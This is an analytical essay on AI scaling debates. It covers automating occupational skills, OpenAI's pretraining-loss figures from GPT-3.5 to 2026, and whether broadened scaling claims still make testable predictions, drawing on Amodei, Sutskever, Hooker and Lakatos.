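Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with tasks that nobody has tested the models on yet. In a September 2026 analysis, Forethought argues that this won't prevent rapid automation. It distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the algorithm, can learn either game. Similarly, a physicist can't practise medicine, but the human brain can learn both. Forethought expects AI systems to automate AI research first, then discover an algorithm that learns new work from about as much experience as a person needs.

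With such an algorithm, collecting the data would be quick. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. Covering 800 occupations would take 800,000 people, but they would do their usual jobs instead of writing training exercises. Forethought is less sure that employers would share the recordings, since a company's private knowledge is often its main advantage. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the burst of automated research.

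This reply to Patel works only if somebody finds the new algorithm. Forethought largely agrees with him about current methods. It describes generalisation from reinforcement learning as still "fairly limited", and accepts that automating AI research may require special data for most parts of the job. It also identifies a ceiling at human quality. So far, better data has come from getting more out of human experts and the things they have built. Once models surpass the experts, they will have to create better examples themselves, which Forethought thinks is possible but slower.

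Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that the first step would go so smoothly. He told Transformer that research depends on skills that exist only in people's heads, such as judging which experiment to run or managing a huge computing cluster. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, the first round of recordings would fail and the delays would add up to years. Forethought, however, would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time.

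If Forethought is right, the general-method reading will eventually prove correct, but because of a new learning algorithm rather than more environments. Under the any-input reading, expert hours could count as an input alongside compute, but Mercor's single training run provides only one data point, which isn't enough to fit a curve and predict the next.

### Hours of human work per new skill

The dispute would be easier to settle if laboratories published how many hours of human work each new skill required. Let h_i be the hours that people spend to bring a model up to a fixed standard in the i-th occupation it learns. The total for n occupations is then

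H = h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n

Suppose the first occupation takes 18,000 hours, enough for 1,800 tasks at ten hours each. If every later occupation takes as long, 800 occupations need 14.4 million hours. If the i-th occupation instead takes 1/i as long as the first, all 800 need about 131,000 hours, less than 1% as many. Real totals would be much larger, since each occupation involves many skills and a score of 26.6% is far from competence. But if the hours per occupation stayed flat, that would support the comparison with expert systems, while a steep fall would mean that compute and earlier learning were replacing human work.

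The standard would have to stay the same across models. Foody says agents currently train mostly on tasks of under ten hours and will soon need some that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours, so the hours per task could rise even as models became easier to teach. To measure transfer, researchers would also need to choose the occupations before training and build no tasks for some of them. The count would have to include the experts who write the rubrics, the people who check them, and the engineers who build the software.

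Suppliers' revenue growth can't replace this measurement, because revenue rises both when each skill takes more work and when each takes less but laboratories respond by buying many more. The laboratories and their suppliers have the timesheets and test scores needed to tell which is happening.

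## OpenAI's pretraining loss from GPT-3.5 to 2026

AI companies rarely publish the internal figures that would show how much each kind of training contributes. In November 2026 OpenAI released some of these figures, the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wanted laboratories to agree on limits to AI development based partly on loss. The figures can also serve as a natural experiment, because loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then fell steeply in 2026.

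### A compressor and its latent abilities

Pachocki calls a pretrained model a compressor. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, a program can use that prediction to store the token in about −log2(p) bits, so better prediction makes a text shorter to store. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of choices. If L is the loss in natural logarithms, then

perplexity = e^L

and log-perplexity is just another name for L. GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 gives a perplexity of 2.7, which means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of 2.1. The storage needed falls from 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token.

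Pachocki, who is in charge of research at OpenAI, gives a simplified account in which a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a compressor on it, and then uses prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to bring out the model's latent capabilities. This is the elicitation reading, though he concedes that newer methods can blur the line between the phases. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could already make good use of a chain of thought, and he says that this led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Models with a loss below 0.8 were much stronger at cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results.

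Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. This weakens the any-input reading, because a trend that predicts loss is of limited use if it doesn't also predict what a model with that loss will do.

### The series, model by model

Zvi Mowshowitz dates the start of the steep fall to GPT-5.3, although the larger GPT-4.5 had already come close to GPT-5.5. The task lengths below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which reports METR's estimates of the longest programming tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human programmer.

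| Model | Pretraining loss | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | close to GPT-5.5 | not given |
| GPT-5.2 | little different from GPT-4 | about 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.82 | not given |
| Model that began to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | not given |

The value for GPT-5.6 Sol is indirect. Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation text, got 0.819, and said this was in the same range as Sol's base model.

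An analysis by METR agrees with thezvi's reading. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the slower rate, loss would have fallen by only about 0.07 between the release of GPT-3.5 and February 2026. It had already fallen by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so it can have declined little overall in the following three years. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the same month the faster decline began.

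At the faster rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the slower rate. But few of the 13 models come after the break, and the analysis dates models by their release. If OpenAI trained a base model long before releasing it, the change would look more sudden than it was.

### Better models with almost the same loss

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 and METR's task length grew eightfold. Task length then grew about ninetyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while loss barely fell. AIME scores also rose, from 9.3% for GPT-4o on the 2024 exam to 100% for GPT-5.2 on the 2025 exam, according to OpenAI's figures in Buntz (2025), *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*. Long task lengths are hard to estimate (METR's range for one model estimated at 12 hours was 5 to 66 hours), but an error of that size would not remove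 a ninetyfold gain.

Each earlier GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You of Epoch AI calculated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Training models to reason offered comparable gains for far less compute.

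Industry analysts Kourabi and Patel went further in January 2026, writing that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, so 18 months of progress came only from post-training and more reinforcement learning compute. We would expect a flat curve if they are right, but the curve doesn't prove their claim, since separately trained models can also have similar losses. If they are right, GPT-5.2 is better compared with GPT-4o than with GPT-4, because it shares GPT-4o's base model.

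This period is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's progress came mostly from post-training and inference compute. It is much weaker evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped working, because OpenAI released only one model from such a run. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from scaling up pretraining in the same period.

GPT-4.5, the one large run, was widely seen as a disappointment. If its loss was close to GPT-5.5's, it was lower than GPT-5.2's, yet You believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. A lower loss evidently did not make up for weaker post-training. But GPT-4.5's pretraining may have helped later models in a way that isn't reflected in their own losses. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a suggestion from SemiAnalysis, the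 firm Kourabi and Patel write for, that OpenAI was using Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, to write training data for smaller models and judge their answers. If so, some of the apparent gain from post-training came from a larger pretraining run.

Base models with equal loss can also differ in ability. A developer can add worked mathematics to the pretraining text and improve a model's reasoning without changing how well it predicts OpenAI's test text. We therefore can't infer from the flat stretch whether GPT-4 already had GPT-5.2's abilities in latent form. Experiments that give a base model hundreds of attempts test this more directly. We also can't use the flat stretch to separate the effects of better training and longer answers, which Ord tried to do with Anthropic's models.

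### New abilities as loss fell in 2026

The 2026 models are better evidence that pretraining matters, because loss and abilities changed together. OpenAI's post-training had improved for years, but its models produced groundbreaking mathematics only once they had a better base model. This fits Pachocki's view that pretraining creates abilities and later training brings them out.

But OpenAI's newer models in 2026 also had more reinforcement learning and better software around them, and thezvi objects that lower loss and better performance in mathematics may have coincided without one causing the other, since nearly everything about these models improves over time. Pachocki's account doesn't include results for the 0.76 model with an older model's post-training, or for an older base model with the new post-training.

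OpenAI could test whether the 2026 fall in loss was necessary by combining an old and a new base model with an old and a new post-training method, then giving all four systems the same inference compute. If the old base model with new post-training solved the same problems as the new base model with it, the fall in loss was not necessary. If neither change was enough alone, the gain depended on both, as it does with chain-of-thought prompting and model size.

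The fall in loss may owe as much to ideas as to compute. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, though AI systems have contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI solved the problems that had held back its pretraining, applied two years of research at once in a model code-named Spud, and then scaled up quickly with compute it had not been able to use well before. The timing fits, since Spud dates from about March 2026, but gw offers this as a default explanation, not as established fact.

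If gw is right, the steep fall in loss came from a changed recipe as well as a larger run, so it doesn't count as "just scaling" under the fixed-recipe reading. Pachocki's post gives the losses but not the compute, parameter counts or training tokens behind them, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the 2026 models lie on the old scaling curve or below it.

Lower loss also came with uneven gains in ability. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what users wanted, although its base model had a much lower loss than GPT-5.2's. Most of the feedback on it was negative, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its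 Head Gets Dumb*.

### What the loss figures leave out

The most important limit, which Pachocki states himself, is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply that also published Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A flat loss curve is therefore compatible with any amount of progress after pretraining.

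Pachocki also says that nobody knows the floor, or irreducible loss. This matters a great deal for how we read the 2026 fall. If reducible loss falls as C^(−0.175), the rate implied by the Chinchilla exponents given earlier, then going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes

((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/0.175)

times as much effective compute, where E is the floor. The table tries three invented values. All are below 0.68, because Pachocki expects models to reach that level.

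| Floor, E | Share of reducible loss removed | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25% | 5-fold |
| 0.50 | 37% | 14-fold |
| 0.65 | 58% | about 140-fold |

The same fall in loss could therefore represent a modest or an enormous advance. (The exponent comes from models trained on general text, so it may not apply to OpenAI's test set.) The uncertainty matters less for the flat stretch. Even with a floor of 0.65, a drop from 0.91 to 0.89 would correspond to less than a doubling of effective compute.

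The test set consists of code from OpenAI's own codebase. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on this measure most. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general ability. The same problem could affect later models to a lesser degree. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its pretraining text in 2026, loss on this test would fall faster than loss on general text, much as matching training data to a benchmark raises the benchmark score.

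A change of tokenizer could distort the earlier part of the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If o200k split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. A later model that scored 0.91 would have improved by about 0.05 on GPT-4's scale, a third of the later fall from 0.91 to 0.76.

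Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests that laboratories report bits per byte, which removes this problem. For a text of B bytes that a tokenizer splits into T tokens,

bits per byte = (L / ln 2) × (T / B)

so fewer tokens offset the higher loss on each one.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible, partly because the test set is small. Ord could be right about the flat stretch, where a change of tokenizer may have hidden some progress in pretraining. But a hidden gain of 0.05 would still be smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so it could hardly account for a ninetyfold increase in task length. The tokenizer change also would not explain the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again at about that time.

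## How the meaning of scale widened, and what the wide claim still predicts

OpenAI's loss curve tracks scaling as people used the word in 2020, when it referred to a model's parameters, training data and training compute. By 2026 people also talked about scaling reinforcement learning, reasoning time, agents and training environments. If people call every input that turns out to help a kind of scale, no result could count against the claim that scale drives progress. Whether this has happened depends on when people named each new input and what they said it would do.

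### From three quantities to three laws

The exponents Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020 let a developer estimate a larger model's loss before training it. OpenAI added two more inputs when it announced o1 in September 2024. It wrote in a chart caption, reproduced in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, that o1's performance "smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute", meaning compute for reinforcement learning and for inference. OpenAI published the curves with the model, so they described a gain it had already made.

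Early in 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia turned this into a general scheme. In *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, Nvidia's Kari Briski wrote that AI now had "three distinct laws", for pretraining, post-training and test-time scaling. The first is the law from 2020. The second covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data. It also covers pruning, which shrinks a finished model, and quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely.

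Briski gives no formula for either new law. The only figure for post-training is that all the versions different organisations make of one model might together take 30 times the compute of its original pretraining. This is a forecast of demand for chips, which Nvidia sells, and doesn't indicate how much any single model will improve. For test-time scaling, Briski writes that a hard question can take over 100 times the compute of a quick answer, but doesn't say how accuracy depends on that compute.

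By 2026 "scale" also covered things other than compute. In the September discussion that Patel published, Charlie O'Neill summed up the current recipe as the Transformer's self-attention, reinforcement learning and "scaling up RL environments". These environments have no standard measure of size. ByteDance's July 2026 scaling law for agents has a formula, but its input is hours of work, not compute.

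### Amodei's seven items

Dario Amodei says he has meant the same thing by scaling since 2017. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview Patel published in February 2026, he described a document he had written called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that "all the cleverness, all the techniques" matter little compared with about seven things. Amodei had given a different version of the list in August 2023, in Patel's *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*.

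| August 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | not mentioned |
| Compute | Raw compute |
| Quantity of data | Quantity of data |
| Quality of data | Quality and breadth of data |
| Loss function, such as next-word prediction or reinforcement learning | An objective that can "scale to the moon", such as pretraining or reinforcement learning |
| not mentioned | Length of training |
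| Symmetries (an architecture that suits the structure of the data) | not mentioned |
| Conditioning (numerically stable training) | Two items on normalisation and conditioning |
| One item he had forgotten | |

Both versions include data quality and the choice of objective. If the hypothesis is right, developers should have expected better-chosen text and reinforcement learning to help. In the 2023 interview, a year before o1, Amodei also guessed that reinforcement learning would become important for models that act in the world over long periods. He therefore didn't add this part of the wider meaning after seeing the results. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* also concludes that he is not rewriting his own history.

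For the years before 2023, though, the public evidence is mostly Amodei's memory. He had not published the document by then, and his dates for it differ. In 2023 he placed it around the time of the Transformer paper (June 2017), and in 2026 he placed it just after the release of GPT-1 (June 2018). He also left the number of items open: "There could be nine, there could be five."

Neither version of the list mentions inference compute, tools or the harness, so neither gave a reason to expect that o1 would do better with more reasoning per answer, or that Astra would gain 37 points from a change of software.

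Architecture appears only in the 2023 version, under symmetries. Amodei explained that an LSTM cuts the model off from distant text, and largely agreed with Patel that the Transformer removed a hindrance rather than making compute more powerful. He added that people don't realize something is blocking the compute until they need to free it. This makes the symmetries item very hard to refute, because any better architecture will have removed some hindrance, and nobody has to name it beforehand. The 2026 version is easier to test. Taken literally, it leaves out the Transformer, even though the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

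The hypothesis could also have survived a failure of larger pretraining runs, because the item on objectives allows such a failure to be blamed on one objective. In 2023 Patel asked Amodei how he would explain a plateau in scaling. Amodei thought a plateau unlikely, but said that if a much larger model were no better under any architecture, he would blame next-word prediction, which may give too little weight to rare but essential words. Developers would then have to try some form of reinforcement learning, he said.

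### Sutskever, Hooker and the people who won't choose

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, thinks the word "scaling" is no longer useful. In November 2025, in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said it was now the age of research again, "just with big computers". He had dated the periods differently about a year earlier, when he told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling, as Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl report in *Is AI progress slowing down?*.

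Sutskever used "scaling" to mean one recipe, in which a developer combines compute and data with a network of a certain size. Companies loved this recipe as a low-risk investment, because they knew a larger run would give them something, whereas research might not. He had read on Twitter that companies were spending more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, but he said "I wouldn't even call it scaling", because a better method might use the same compute far more productively. He admitted that the line between scaling and simply using resources is "a little bit ambiguous".

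His objection makes sense if a claim of scaling is meant to predict how much improvement more spending will bring. Investors who hear "scaling" and think of the 2020 curves will expect a reliability that nobody has shown for most of the newer inputs. Sutskever has his own interest here, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to try something different.

Sutskever also forecast that 100 times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but "something important" will still be missing. Since he won't say what, his forecast is about as hard to test as the claims he criticises. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 doesn't refute it, because he had allowed for "souped-up pre-training" with a different recipe, which is close to gw's account of what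 OpenAI did.

He supports his preference for research by pointing out that past breakthroughs used little compute. AlexNet, the image classifier that started the current boom in 2012, used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64. But he agrees with Patel that the Transformer became standard only after people had validated it with more and more compute.

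In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker asked whether bigger is always better, because governments had begun to regulate models by their training compute. Her 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, answers that it is not, according to a summary by DAIR.AI. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that Hooker found the same trend in two years of entries to a public leaderboard.

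These comparisons weaken the case for more parameters more than the case for more compute. By the 6ND estimate, training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3, because Meta trained it on so much text. The newsletter Normal Tech has described this pattern of training smaller models for longer. The comparisons also set new recipes against old ones, so they don't show that a small model can beat a large one when both use the newest recipe.

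Hooker credits much of the progress to techniques that add little training compute: instruction tuning, distillation, chain-of-thought reasoning, training on human preferences, and retrieval. She expects more progress from inference compute and synthetic data. Nvidia lists all of these except retrieval under its second and third scaling laws. Hooker and Nvidia largely agree about what works, but Hooker calls it the death of scaling and Nvidia calls it two new kinds of scaling. Experiments on whether the techniques help could not settle which description is right.

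An older view treats scaling and new ideas as parts of one activity. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, attributed progress to a "virtuous recipe" of searching for better architectures, building larger datasets and scaling computation. They measured power laws in several fields three years before Kaplan and colleagues did. Researchers can also use these curves to choose between designs. They train each design at a few small sizes, fit a curve to its results, and pick the one with the best forecast at the size they plan to use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that better architectures and training algorithms have steeper scaling laws, so one graph can show the value of both the compute and the idea.

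O'Neill's comparison with Moore's law fits this view, since he sees a smooth curve as the result of many separate breakthroughs. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, described a related trade-off in an earlier interview with Patel. He said developers might have to put a lot of effort into one skill, whereas a stronger model might do the right thing without any training data for that skill. If so, scale and detailed work can partly substitute for each other.

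The one-activity view still predicts that progress would slow if researchers stopped finding improvements, even if compute kept growing at the same rate. On the fixed-recipe reading, more compute should be enough to prevent that slowdown.

### Neptune, Vulcan and the new scaling laws

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge a theory that keeps changing. He observed that scientists rarely abandon a theory when a prediction fails. Instead, they keep its core and revise the assumptions around it, which can be reasonable. Lakatos called a series of revisions progressive if it predicts new facts that rival theories make unlikely and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if it only accommodates known results.

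Astronomy has good examples of testable revisions. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory, proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that spot. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. The second revision was wrong, but astronomers could still test it because they knew where to look.

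The core of the wide scaling claim is that general learning methods keep improving as developers give them more resources, and the revisions add new inputs to the list of resources. Inference compute does fairly well by Lakatos's standard. In 2021, three years before o1, Jones published curves for the trade-off between training compute and search compute in the board game Hex. Anyone who extended the idea to language models then was making a risky prediction that turned out well. Reinforcement learning does less well, because Amodei named it in advance but gave no curve. Nvidia's post-training law, as Briski states it, only groups techniques already known to work.

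### A forecast of 40% and a law found afterwards

An invented example shows what a forecast adds. Suppose that a laboratory trains three models, on 100, 200 and 400 RL environments, and tests them on office jobs for which it has built no environments. They succeed 20%, 24% and 28% of the time. Each doubling adds 4 points, so with n environments the expected success rate in per cent is

S(n) = 20 + 4 log2(n/100)

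The laboratory publishes this formula and forecasts 40% for a run with 3,200 environments. A sceptic replies that the early gains came from chance overlaps between the training tasks and the office jobs, and that scores will stay near 28%. A result of 39% would support the laboratory's forecast, and 29% would support the sceptic's.

A second laboratory publishes no forecast before releasing an agent that scores 40%, up from 28% for its predecessor. It then notices that the new agent has twice as much memory and announces a scaling law of 12 points per doubling of memory. The law fits perfectly, but a formula with two adjustable constants can fit any two scores. The agent also trained on eight times as many environments, and a law of 4 points per doubling of environments fits just as well. The two laws differ only in their predictions for future systems. If the laboratory doubles the memory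 again and changes nothing else, the first law predicts 52% and the second 40%. A claim about an input identified after the gain can therefore still become a real hypothesis, once somebody commits to a forecast for the next run.

The unit being counted also matters. Suppose the first laboratory's large run scores only 32%, which is what the formula gives for 800 environments. The laboratory could say that three-quarters of its 3,200 environments were near-copies of others and shouldn't count. That might be true, but if the laboratory can recount after seeing the score, its forecast can't fail.

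A correct forecast also proves little if every explanation predicts the same thing. The smooth curve for repeated sampling, for example, can't show that a model reasons well, because random guessing can produce it too.

A wide claim about scaling therefore predicts something only if its defenders name the input before the larger run, fix its unit, state the expected curve, and choose a test for which a rival explanation predicts a different result. Several of the claims meet some of these conditions.

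| Claim | Input named before the larger run? | Unit | Curve | Result that would favour a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute lowers loss (Kaplan and colleagues) | Yes | FLOP | Power law | Loss stops falling |
| Post-training improves models (Briski) | No | None | None | None stated |
| Reinforcement learning compute raises pass rates (Khatri and colleagues) | Forecast and result published together | GPU-hours | S-curve | Scores pass the fitted ceiling |
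| Agents learn from long experience (ByteDance) | Forecast and result published together | Hours | S-curve | Many short runs do as well as one long run |
| Broader reinforcement learning gives general skills (Amodei) | Yes | None | None | Skills stay within the trained tasks |

Khatri and colleagues and ByteDance each checked their curves against the later part of the same run. This is a real test, but readers have to trust that the researchers didn't choose the formula after seeing how the runs ended. Publishing the forecast beforehand removes that doubt, and the 2020 curves were published before the later models they were used to predict.

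### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

Even the best-supported claim in the table concerns loss, while most people care about what models can do. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a "weak" hypothesis, that test loss falls as a power law of compute, from a "strong" one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. (Gwern uses the same two words for a different distinction.) They consider the weak version falsifiable but uninteresting by itself. They argue that the strong version, the one investors and philosophers care about, can't be refuted because its defenders don't say which abilities will appear or when.

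Amodei conceded much of this in 2023, when he said that researchers can sometimes predict loss to several significant figures, but that specific abilities are as hard to predict as the weather on a particular day. Pachocki's forecast that new abilities will appear at a lower loss has the same weakness. A forecaster could fix it by naming a test and a score. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin would still ask whether the test measures the ability in question, because researchers lack good theories of what abilities an AI system has.

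Scaling curves are an even weaker guide to commercial value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws.

The most informative prediction left in the wide claim is that models will improve at tasks for which nobody has built a reinforcement learning environment. Amodei says that Anthropic doesn't build environments to cover every skill, but hopes for the kind of generalisation that appeared between GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of web pages. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could roughly continue the pattern, although it had never seen that exact task. Amodei expects similar generalisation as reinforcement learning spreads from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks.

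Sutskever doubts that current methods generalise so well. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours. In the September 2026 discussion, Beren Millidge described a similar outcome, in which AI systems excel at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but disappoint elsewhere. He thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.

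Amodei and Sutskever therefore expect different results on the same kind of test. But in the February interview, Amodei didn't say how many environments a model should need, or how much it should improve at work it has never practised.
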